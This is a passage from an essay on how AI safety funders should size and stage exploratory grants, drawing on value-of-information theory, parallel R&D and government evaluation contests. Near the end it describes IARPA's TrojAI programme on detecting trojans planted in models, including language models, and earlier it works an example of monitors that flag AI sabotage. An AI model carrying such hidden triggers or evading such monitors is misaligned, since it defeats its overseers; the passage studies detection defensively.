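- **Contact between fields.** The founders expect a partial success in one line of research to fill a gap in another. Groups that share ideas only every six months would get few chances to do this if superintelligence is a few years away.
- **Automation.** They expect most of their impact to come from using AI to do research, which requires good engineers and a great deal of computing.
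- **Security.** AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with outsiders who can't protect them, and one large organisation can spread the cost of protection over many projects.
- **Fundraising.** They expect one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones.

The best argument that a small trial would mislead is that it misses most of the interaction between fields. Resolution lists five research areas of interest, which make ten possible pairs. A pilot in one area tests none of those pairs, and a pilot in two areas tests one. If most of the value comes from combinations, five separate pilots, one in each area, could all disappoint even though a combined program would succeed. But almost any team could use this excuse for weak early results, so a funder can reasonably ask which pair should produce results first, and how soon.

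The grant to Resolution was a bet on people with long records, made without a small trial of the new organisation. The institute's alignment team and Timaeus had already worked together, which served as a trial of that pairing, and the founders cite the experience as a main reason for joining forces. The institute's team had also run the £30 million Alignment Project, and Irving had helped to develop the technique that AI companies now use most to align their models.

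Automation is the least tested part of the plan. Resolution is not confident that it will work in time, because AI systems make mistakes, some of which are very hard to catch in research. Coefficient could have paid the founders a few million dollars to try AI-assisted theory for six months before committing the rest. But the full $160 million grant may also serve as a trial of whether Resolution can explore many lines of research in parallel. If it can show this, Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million, so the $160 million is an exploratory grant for a donor who might later give $1 billion.

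### Teams that short grants cannot hire

To join a one-year pilot, people must leave secure jobs for work that may soon end. Suppose a project needs five particular researchers, and each has a 60% chance of accepting a one-year post. If they decide independently, there is only an 8% chance that all five will accept. If a longer commitment raises each person's chance to 90%, the chance that all five will accept rises to 59%. A funder who offers the short grant will therefore usually test a weaker team, and if that team fails, its failure is poor evidence of how the first-choice team would have done.

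Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to pay well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer. It would struggle to do either with a series of one-year grants. Yet one of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured academic post to work on alignment at Timaeus, a far smaller organisation than Resolution plans to be. So some excellent people will take the risk of leaving a secure job, and a funder can reduce that risk for others by promising a year's salary if the project ends, which would cost much less than funding the whole project for three years.

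Large commitments also affect everyone else who is hiring. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it will mostly compete for researchers whom other new teams would want. If a $160 million grant turns out to be a mistake, the loss therefore includes the work those researchers would have done elsewhere.

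### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also opened a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* describes talented people as the bottleneck, and the programme supplements the usual open call with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. The amounts are large for new organisations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months of planning and early research, then $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow over 18 to 36 months, with a higher tier of $20 million to more than $200 million.

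These tiers look like staged funding, but a team can move through them quickly or skip them. A new organisation with a "world-class founding team" can apply for the top tier immediately. A team in the lowest tier can ask for more after three months if it has tested a few ideas and one has gained traction. This flexibility removes much of the delay that fixed review dates cause.

Letting teams choose when to apply weakens the evidence. Suppose a team tries five ideas that don't work, each with a 20% chance of looking good after three months. The chance that at least one looks good is 67%, and the team will apply with that one. Coefficient can correct for this by asking how many ideas the team tried and by repeating the successful test before it pays for the next tier. These checks matter more for nonprofits than for businesses because, as Coefficient warns applicants, a nonprofit has no rising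 revenue to show that its work is succeeding.

Several of Coefficient's other large grants in 2026 are easier to reconcile with staged funding. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Both organizations had been publishing work for years. The initial $10 million for mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute is harder to reconcile with staging, because it was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

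### What a delay costs

Speed matters because a decision can come too late. Developers may already have built the AI systems that an intervention would have made safer, or a government may already have written its rules. If the chance of this is λ per year, a funder who waits *T* years keeps on average a fraction

e^(−λ*T*)

of the value. (Strictly, λ is a continuous rate, so λ = 0.2 means an 18% chance within a year.)

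In the example of A and B, the strong pilot raised the expected value from 50 to 59.5. Before counting its cost, the pilot is worth waiting for only if

59.5 × e^(−λ*T*) > 50, which gives λ*T* < ln(59.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.174

| λ per year | Longest worthwhile wait for the strong pilot | Longest worthwhile wait for a perfect pilot | Expected value if the strong pilot takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 months | 36 months | 53.8 |
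| 0.2 | 10 months | 18 months | 48.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 7 months | 36.1 |
| 1.0 | 2 months | 4 months | 21.9 |

If running the pilot reduces the benefit by 2 units, the longest worthwhile wait falls from ten months to eight at λ = 0.2, and from four months to three at λ = 0.5. Funders who don't think in yearly rates can instead estimate how long it will be until a decision is as likely as not to be too late. As a rule of thumb, the longest worthwhile wait for the strong pilot is about a quarter of that time. That is nine months if the estimate is three years, and two and a half years if it is ten.

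These limits are short because the funder already has a good alternative in A. The project from the discussion of real options wasn't worth funding whole, so its pilot could take nearly two years and still be worthwhile, even at λ = 0.5. Urgency is therefore a good reason to skip a pilot only when the project already looks worth scaling.

Funders can also save time without giving up any evidence. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post urging donors to give sooner, good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. At λ = 0.5, that wait loses 12% to 22% of the value, while a six-week wait loses about 6%. Coefficient has cut steps from its process, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

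### The debate about when to spend

Other researchers have studied how fast AI safety funders should spend their money overall. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an early toy model in which the recommended spending rate is about 3% of capital a year once the median forecast puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few decades. AGI here means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

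Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. In their model, one funder buys research and influence over AI developers, and each extra dollar spent in a year buys less than the one before. As the funder's preparations grow, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

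The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by 2030 and safety was hard to achieve. If AGI was likely only by 2050 and safety was hard, the best rate fell to about 5% or 6%, because a funder with more time could save until it had enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer stressed that the figures depend on their own guesses about the inputs. Their model also leaves out any attempt by the funder to learn which projects work, so it supports spending sooner, which could include exploratory grants, but doesn't show that the money should go into a few large grants.

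Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how much efforts to prevent an AI takeover would achieve on different timelines. For people who can do the work themselves, it favours scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated at the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, but for funders it favours the later end. It argues that funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years, and that they might later be able to buy unlimited research labour from AI systems.

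Forethought's Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson took this further in a podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that large donors should save most of their money for a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They said investments might grow 10 to 100 times and AI workers would remove the hiring bottleneck. MacAskill's main worry was that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

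Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that a large donor should give away 30% to 50% of its budget before the end of 2029, rather than the 5% in a draft by MacAskill. Other future donors also hold shares in AI companies, so their money could grow too. A donor who provides half of this year's funding with $1 billion could wait until it became $10 billion, only for that to be 1% of the total. This calculation assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of all funding, which is a large simplification. Manifund also stands to gain from this advice, because it suggested its own regranting programme as a place to put $100 million.

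Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made a blunter objection to saving in remarks quoted in the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argued that by the time the savings are ready, either humanity will have lost or funding will be abundant. Another commenter thought saving made more sense for donors who worry less about extinction and more about how good the future will be if humanity survives.

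The two camps are closer on exploratory grants than on total spending. MacAskill makes an exception for spending now that lets a donor give more effectively later, and Manifund argues that early grants provide information and practice. *We need unhobbled donors* argues for granting money quickly, but with small donors seeding many approaches so that larger donors have something to scale. A funder could accept almost any of these positions and still run pilots this year. The camps mainly disagree about how much money should follow, and when.

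### Lessons from the fast regranting of 2022

AI safety funders have tried giving quickly before. In 2022 the Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a regranting programme. FTX collapsed that November amid fraud, and the fund ended with it. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked what had gone wrong apart from the fraud, because the field seemed to be returning to the same freewheeling style.

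Young had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors in the hope of getting money, and that at least one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. The fund had kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting the community. Austin Chen of Manifund respected the reasoning but thought the secrecy may not have worked, and Manifund now names its regrantors. Young's other main criticism was that nobody had properly investigated the donors.

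This evidence is thin, mostly hearsay from two people in a short online exchange. They did not list bad grants or compare fast grants with slow ones, and Chen thought the main errors were omissions. But the complaint about favouritism fits a risk that Karnofsky accepted in 2016, when he argued that a funder seeking hits shouldn't exclude the ideas of friends who share its values. His safeguards were to disclose such ties and to look hard for opposing views. Both take time, so they are easy to drop when a funder is in a hurry. Checking the donor matters most for a grantee like Resolution, which will start with a single funder and hire dozens of people based on that funder's promise.

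### Testing without holding up the money

The delay calculation assumes that a funder does nothing while it waits. It could instead scale A at once and test B alongside it. Suppose the scale-up money goes out evenly over three years, and the strong pilot of B takes one year. If B passes, the funder moves the remaining two-thirds of the money to B. Leaving aside any loss from delay, the expected value is

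(1/3) × 50 + (2/3) × 59.5 = 56.3

A higher λ shrinks the gain of 6.3 but cannot make it negative, because delay reduces the value of later spending on both A and B. The funder risks only the cost of the pilot. The plan requires that A can lose its funding after a year without wasting what it has built, and that B can still do well with less money. A training course might meet the first condition, but an organisation that has just hired 60 people on a promise of several years' work would not.

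Coefficient could also test rivals to Resolution with other money, since $160 million is less than a sixth of what it expects to commit in 2026. Finding enough good researchers for those rivals could be harder than finding the money, especially if Resolution has already hired them.

Faster pilots would help too, and AI systems that run experiments are starting to make them possible. According to Resolution, coding agents have improved so quickly since late 2025 that automated experiments are now feasible, though AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at choosing which experiments to run. Pilots made up of short computer experiments should speed up the most, while a policy project that has to persuade legislators will speed up much less.

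Suppose a pilot takes a year, with three months for the funder's decision, three for hiring and six for experiments. If AI cuts the experiments to two months, the pilot takes eight, which is within the ten-month limit at λ = 0.2. But the same tools also speed up AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of this acceleration and hoped the industry would slow down. If λ rises to 0.3, the limit falls to seven months and the eight-month pilot is too long. The funder could bring it back within the limit by deciding in one month instead of three.

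Heavy use of AI could also make pilots more expensive. If one researcher used $2,000 of AI a day, for example, a $100,000 exploratory grant would pay for 50 days of use and leave nothing for salaries.

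## How large exploratory grants should be, and how many to make

A funder with a fixed budget for exploration can make many small grants or a few larger ones. Smaller grants cover more interventions, but each result is less reliable. Below a certain size, a grant may produce too little evidence to affect any decision.

### When a small grant is worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the slope of V(*x*) is zero at *x* = 0, where V(*x*) is the value of an amount *x* of information before subtracting its cost. At any positive price, a small enough amount then costs more than it is worth, so a buyer should buy either none or a substantial amount.

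Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the two conditions. First, information must build up smoothly, so that a little more of it changes the chance of each possible result only slightly. Second, a slight change in beliefs must lead to at most a slight change in the choice. The original choice was already the best, so moving slightly away from it gains almost nothing, just as a small step near the top of a hill barely changes your height.

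Chade and Schlee also show how easily these conditions fail. If two options are tied, even a faint hint can change the choice, so even a little information has value. The same is true if a little information brings a small chance of a decisive answer. In the example of A and B, the weak pilot was worth nothing. Suppose a cheap test instead has a 10% chance of proving that B works if it does, and never gives a false proof. The funder would switch to B 2.5% of the time and gain 70 each time, so the test is worth 1.75. A small grant is therefore better spent on an attempt at a conclusive demonstration than on a slightly better estimate.

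The result can also fail when a buyer measures information by the number of observations, because the first few observations help most in distinguishing good options from bad. In several models of this kind, a consumer deciding how much of a product to buy gains from even a tiny sample. A funder who can adjust the size of a scale-up grant is in a similar position, but one who must choose all or nothing is not. However, Chade and Schlee give another example in which each observation is worth more than the last, and they doubt that any general theorem can rule out such cases.

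Later work has narrowed the question without settling it. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition, depending only on the information, under which the first small amount is worthless to every decision-maker. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. A funder buys information with money, so the practical question is how quickly a particular kind of grant produces evidence as spending increases.

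### Two candidates, level or apart

Suppose a funder must scale one of two interventions. Let *D* be the worth of the second minus the worth of the first. The funder's prior for *D* is a normal distribution with mean *M* and standard deviation *s* = 1. A grant of one unit measures *D* with a standard error of σ = 4, and a grant of *n* units with a standard error of 4/√*n*. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive an exact formula for the value of such a test, which one can write as

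value = *r* × φ(*M*/*r*) − |*M*| × Φ(−|*M*|/*r*), where *r* = *s*² ÷ √(*s*² + σ²/*n*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The quantity *r* is the standard deviation of the change the result will make to the funder's estimate of *D*.

| Size of the grant | *r* | Value if the candidates start level | Value if one starts ahead by 1 |
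|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| 4 units | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 16 units | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.025 |
| Perfect information | 1 | 0.40 | 0.083 |

If the candidates start with equal estimates, any result determines the choice, and a one-unit grant provides a quarter of the value of perfect information. If one candidate starts ahead by 1, the result has to move the estimate by more than 1 to change the choice. The chance of that is about one in 50,000 with a one-unit grant and about one in 13 with a 16-unit grant.

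When one candidate is ahead by 1, each extra unit is worth more than the one before until the grant reaches 8 units. The average value per unit keeps rising until about 17 units. If every unit costs the same, the funder should therefore spend at least that much on this comparison or nothing.

Now suppose the funder faces 16 separate decisions of this kind and has 16 units to spend across all of them. The table gives the total value of three ways to divide the money.

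| Division of 16 units | Every pair level | One candidate ahead by 1 in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on each of 16 pairs | 1.55 | 0.00002 |
| 4 units on each of 4 pairs | 0.71 | 0.008 |
| 16 units on one pair | 0.28 | 0.025 |

Spreading exploratory money is more than five times as good as concentrating it when the candidates in each pair are tied, but nearly worthless otherwise. Because exploratory money is most useful when candidates are nearly tied, a funder should look for close decisions before deciding how large the grants should be. The funder must also be unsure which candidate is better. If *s* were 0.1 instead of 1, even perfect information about a tied pair would be worth only 0.04, because the wrong choice would be only slightly worse than the right one.

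Researchers more often set the size of a test with a power calculation. They pick the smallest effect they care about and make the test large enough that an effect of that size would have a good chance, typically 80%, of producing a statistically significant result. Azevedo and colleagues compare the two methods for a firm with 1,000 business units that is considering an idea it expects to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a test in all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110 units and gains 0.16% of revenue on average. The power calculation gives 890 units, and a firm that runs that test and adopts the idea only after a significant result can expect to lose 0.5% of revenue. With different figures, the power calculation could instead produce too small a test, since it doesn't account for the cost of testing or what the firm already believes.

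### How many candidates to test for one scale-up grant

Often many candidates compete for one scale-up grant. Suppose the funder considers them equally promising, with the worth of each following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a one-unit grant measures that worth with a standard error of 4. The funder divides *N* units equally among *k* candidates and scales the one with the best result. Compared with picking at random, the expected gain is

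*e*(*k*) × √(*N* ÷ (*N* + 16*k*))

where *e*(*k*) is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.27 for six and 1.77 for sixteen.

| Candidates tested | Gain with 16 units in total | Gain with 64 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The best number of grants is six with a budget of 16 units and nine with a budget of 64. With four times the money, the funder should make 50% more grants, each more than two and a half times as large.

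Testing too few candidates reduces the gain more than testing too many, but the gain hardly changes near the best number. With 16 units, four grants achieve 96% of the gain from six, so a funder short of grantmakers should probably make four. The best number also falls from six to four if each team spends its first unit on hiring and equipment before it learns anything. Successive halving, which drops the weaker half after each round, could improve on equal grants if the funder has time for several rounds.

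### When a few interventions are far better than the rest

If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, enormous successes are almost impossible. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and considers a firm that can test many ideas on a limited number of users and adopt every idea that looks good. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, the firm should run many small tests instead of a few large ones.

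The condition concerns how quickly very good ideas become rare. Suppose that, among very good ideas, the chance of one being better than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), so an idea twice as good is 2^α times as rare. The first few users in a test are extremely valuable if α is below 3, meaning that an idea twice as good is less than eight times as rare. If α is above 3, they are worth almost nothing, as Radner and Stiglitz found.

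A rough argument explains the 3. A test on *n* users has a standard error proportional to 1/√*n*. If the test is small, the firm should adopt an idea only when the result is several standard errors above zero, so it finds only those ideas whose benefit exceeds some multiple of 1/√*n*. Adding up the benefits of all such ideas gives

value of one test ∝ *n*^((α − 1)/2)

If the firm replaces each test with four tests a quarter of the size, it multiplies the total value by about 2^(3 − α). That doubles the total if α is 2 and halves it if α is 4.

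In a 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from nearly 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each. For the firm's main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15, so an idea twice as good was only a little more than twice as rare. A test on one million users would have captured 75% of the value of a test on 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%, if the extra ideas were as good as the others.

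The estimates for two measures of long-term use were much higher, at about 4.0 and 3.8, but less certain. Bing's engineers consider these measures more important, but base most decisions on short-term ones because tests rarely detect any change in long-term use. The evidence for running many small tests is therefore strongest for the outcomes that are easiest to change.

Nobody has comparable data on AI safety interventions, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings, including newer software products. Karnofsky's argument for hits-based giving implies a fat tail, but it rests on selected examples. No safety intervention can remove more than all of the risk, so the distribution of effects has an upper limit and, strictly, cannot have a fat tail. This matters little in practice if the best interventions are still hundreds of times better than the typical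 one, because small tests would then lose their advantage only when grants are extremely small.

A more serious difficulty is that a small test may not reveal the outlier. At Bing, an idea with ten times the effect produces ten times the change in the measure, apart from noise. Many safety tests, however, have a ceiling. A monitor that misses one sabotage attempt in 1,000 is ten times as reliable as one that misses one in 100, but in a test with 50 attempts, either would probably catch them all. The effects of interventions could therefore have a very fat tail while the results of small pilots had almost none. Many small grants make sense when an exceptional intervention would stand out in a cheap test. Otherwise, spreading the money thinly makes each test less reliable and brings little benefit.

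Bing could also adopt every good idea, and it had more ideas than it tested. A safety funder can scale only some interventions, and each additional exploratory grant takes staff time. These differences are reasons to make fewer, larger grants, even if the tail is as fat as Bing's.

### Bad ideas and bad teams

A pilot tests the team as well as the approach. If one team tries an approach and fails, the approach may be bad, or another team might have made it work. Giving the same team more money reduces the random error in its results but doesn't show whether another team would have succeeded.

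Suppose that results vary between pilots for three reasons, which are the quality of the approach, the quality of the team and random error. Call their variances *I*, *T* and *E*, where *E* is the random error with one standard grant. If *k* teams try the same approach independently and each receives *g* standard grants, the share of the variance in their average result that comes from the approach is

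*I* ÷ (*I* + *T*/*k* + *E*/(*kg*))

The table assumes that the three variances are equal.

| Teams on each approach | Money for each approach | Share of variance due to the approach |
|---|---|---|
| One | One standard grant | 33% |
| One | Two standard grants | 40% |
| One | Unlimited | 50% |
| Two | One standard grant, split equally | 40% |
| Two | Two standard grants, one each | 50% |

Giving a second team its own grant adds as much as giving the first team unlimited money. Splitting one grant between two teams does as well as doubling the first team's grant, provided each team can do useful work with half a grant.

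However, while a funder has plenty of equally promising approaches, testing another approach is a better use of a grant than adding a team to one already being tested. A funder with six standard grants could test six approaches with one team each, three with two, or two with three. If it then scales the best approach, the expected gains are 0.73, 0.60 and 0.44 standard deviations of approach quality, respectively. Testing six approaches still gives the largest gain if differences between teams matter far more than differences between approaches. With *T* nine times as large as *I*, and the same random error as before, the gains are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27.

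Funding a second team to test the same approach becomes more useful when few serious approaches exist, or after a first round has narrowed the field to two or three. It matters most when other people will have to carry out the approach at full scale, as with a training method that AI companies would adopt. If the scale-up grant will go to the team that ran the pilot, the funder has less need to know whether the pilot's results came from the team or the approach, because it is funding both.

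Nobody knows how large *T* is in AI safety, and a funder can estimate it only by backing more than one team on some approaches. When two teams with equal grants try the same approach, the squared difference between their results averages 2(*T* + *E*). Eight such pairs would estimate *T* + *E* with a standard error of about half its true value, which is crude but would show whether the combined effect of teams and luck was small or overwhelming. Each team could then repeat part of its own work to estimate how much of the total was luck. The teams should not share code or advice during the pilot, because that would make their results artificially similar.

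### When it pays to fund approaches in parallel

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages was most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

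*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells the main example from Nelson's 1961 article. A fighter aircraft prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes one good design if it finds any. In the last column, each month of development adds $1 million to the cost.

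| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

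Two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a poor design. If each month saved is worth $1 million, three are best. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had not considered building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. This plan is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest. On these figures, building two prototypes at once is better than building them in sequence if each month saved is worth more than about $510,000.

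AI safety seems to meet Nelson's conditions. An exploratory grant of $200,000 is 1% of a $20 million scale-up grant, whereas the prototype was at least 9% of the cost of the aircraft. People who expect powerful AI soon also value each month highly. But good researchers may be scarcer than money, and a parallel project can occupy a team that another approach needs.

Nelson's prototypes were different designs, and two teams working on the same design would add less. Suppose the 40% chance of a good result combines a 50% chance that the approach is sound with an 80% chance that a team succeeds with a sound approach. Two different approaches then have a 64% chance of at least one good result, but two teams on one approach have only a 48% chance, because both fail if the approach is unsound. The expected cost is $96 million, more than with one team. If the approach is instead 80% likely to be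 sound and each team has a 50% chance of succeeding with a sound approach, a second team raises the chance of a good result from 40% to 60%. The expected cost is then $90 million, the same as with one team, but the work finishes six months sooner. A funder in a hurry should pay for a second team when the approach is probably sound but the first team may well fail.

The American atomic bomb project shows why parallel approaches can be worth funding even when experts have strong opinions. In 1942 the government backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled plans for a centrifuge plant within a year. The project is an extreme case,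 though, because speed mattered more than almost any cost during the war. Scherer also knew of no systematic evidence on how widely organisations fund parallel approaches.

Funders can also combine the two plans by starting several projects at once and adding more if those fail. Scherer calculated the cheapest schedule when each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. It was to start 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods if none had yet succeeded. Starting small saves money because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary, but modest changes to the schedule made little difference. In related calculations, the total number of projects mattered much more than their timing. Starting projects one after another becomes more attractive when later projects can learn from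 finished ones, while running them together becomes more attractive when they can help one another along the way, as Resolution hopes its research areas will.

All of this assumes one funder plans the duplication. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty, but competing firms can duplicate too much. Donors who choose separately could do the same without meaning to, so a funder considering a second team should first check whether another donor is already paying for one.

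## How to make the results of different projects comparable

Paying for several projects helps a funder choose between them only if the funder can compare their results, and often it can't. Each team usually picks the AI model it works on, the baseline it has to beat and the measure it reports. A team that makes all three choices can nearly always report success, so a funder may get encouraging reports from all eight of its pilots and have no better idea of which project to scale.

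### How every project comes to report success

Suppose two teams build monitors that flag an AI agent's work for human review when it looks like sabotage. The first monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts but also flags 10% of honest runs. The second catches 80% and flags 1% of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 is sabotage, people using the first monitor would have to check about 106 flagged runs for every real case they find, compared with about 13 for the second. The first team can hide this and make its monitor look better, without lying, by reporting only its catch rate.

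Weak baselines also make results hard to compare. An improvement from 60% to 90% means little if the 60% came from a careless version of the standard method. Letting each team choose which measure to report is a bigger problem. If a technique is useless and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of making it look good, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A technique that works might pass one fixed measure 80% of the time and at least one of ten almost always. This choice therefore cuts the likelihood ratio of a reported success from 16 to about 2.5.

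Results in language technology research were hard to compare in the 1980s. Researchers agreed little on which data to train and test on, and groups that tested their systems at all often compared them with their own earlier versions instead of with a rival's. American government funders responded by adopting common task evaluation, in which all funded teams work on the same problem and an outside body scores them on the same hidden data with the same measure.

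### DARPA's speech and language programmes

AI funding went into a long slump after a boom in the late 1970s. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They believe no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

From 1987, DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, did much of the scoring. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

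word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a system transcribing a 20-word passage gets two words wrong, misses one and adds one, its error rate is 20%. A computer can calculate this in moments, without anyone having to judge whether the transcript is good. A programme manager could use the error rate to see whether the field was improving from year to year, and which methods were responsible.

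The tests were introduced to guard against fraud, but they also helped the researchers. Teams working on the same data could quickly see whose idea had worked and borrow it, and newcomers could join more easily. Church and Hestness point out that shared tasks and leaderboards have since become common in speech, language, computer vision and machine learning. It is hard to say how much of the technical progress came from the tests, because computers were becoming more powerful and datasets were growing at the same time.

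The measure also did not account for how serious an error was, so dropping the word "not" was penalized no more than dropping "the". The tests did not involve the people who would use the systems, so a lower error rate did not guarantee a more useful product. When teams borrow from each other, they also become more alike, which leaves funders fewer separate approaches to choose from.

### IARPA's forecasting tournament

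IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, went further and used a contest to decide which team to keep. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a forecasting tournament that began with five research teams, each with its own way of recruiting forecasters and combining their answers. IARPA set questions about world events, and the teams submitted probabilities every day. The measure was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

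Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who thinks that an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by answering 70%, so exaggeration does not pay.

IARPA also ran a control group of forecasters and used their combined forecast as the baseline. It wanted teams to beat this baseline by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, reported beating the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also reported beating rival university teams by 30% to 70%. After two years IARPA dropped the other teams.

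Margins that large made the decision easy. The control group mattered as much as the competition, because if the best of the five teams had done no better than a simple average of volunteers, IARPA should have stopped all five.

The tournament compared whole packages of methods. Good Judgment trained its forecasters, put some of them into groups and gave more weight to the best, so its win did not show which of these had helped. The project tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions. In one such experiment, about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. A funder who wants to scale a method, and not just the team that used it, needs experiments like these inside the contest. The questions also had to resolve during the tournament, so the results don't show whether the same methods would work for events ten years away.

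### IARPA's search for tampered models

A later IARPA programme, TrojAI, dealt with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model, such as misreading a stop sign that has a particular sticker on it. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss the trojan. From 2020, IARPA paid four teams to build detectors that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in detail. Reese managed the programme, and many of the co-authors competed in it or built its tests, so their admissions of failure are more persuasive than their claims of success.

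The contest ran in rounds, starting with image classifiers and ending with large language models. The evaluators, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. In most rounds they divided the models into three sets and published the first for training. The second stayed on NIST's computers, where the teams' software had to run without internet access or human help. NIST held back the third to check for overfitting, because teams could submit about every 12 hours and use the scores to tune their detectors to the second set.

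The evaluators also made the task harder by releasing fewer models for training. The first round offered 1,000, but some later rounds offered only one clean model and one with a trojan. This favoured detectors that could adapt to an unfamiliar model.

Their first measure caused trouble. It was cross-entropy, which for each model is

−ln(probability that the detector gave to the correct answer)

This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that is 99.9% confident in every answer, and right nine times in ten, averages 0.69, about the same as one that always answers 50%. Capping its confidence at 90% improves its score to 0.33, although it is no better at finding trojans. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities.

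The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher probability than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A change in the detector's confidence affects the score only if it changes the ranking. IARPA mainly wanted to distinguish trojaned models from clean ones, whereas the forecasting tournament had good reason to reward accurate probabilities.

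The rounds gave the managers results to act on. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, did best on small models and worse as models grew. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the trojan, was slower but arguably the most successful method. Once the teams had converged on these two methods, the programme turned to detection with little data. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as finding them.

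The case for narrowing the field to one team was weaker in TrojAI than in the forecasting tournament. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the benefit of combining detectors varied on the models that NIST had held back. A funder who keeps only the leading team can lose a weaker team whose method detects trojans that the leader's method misses.

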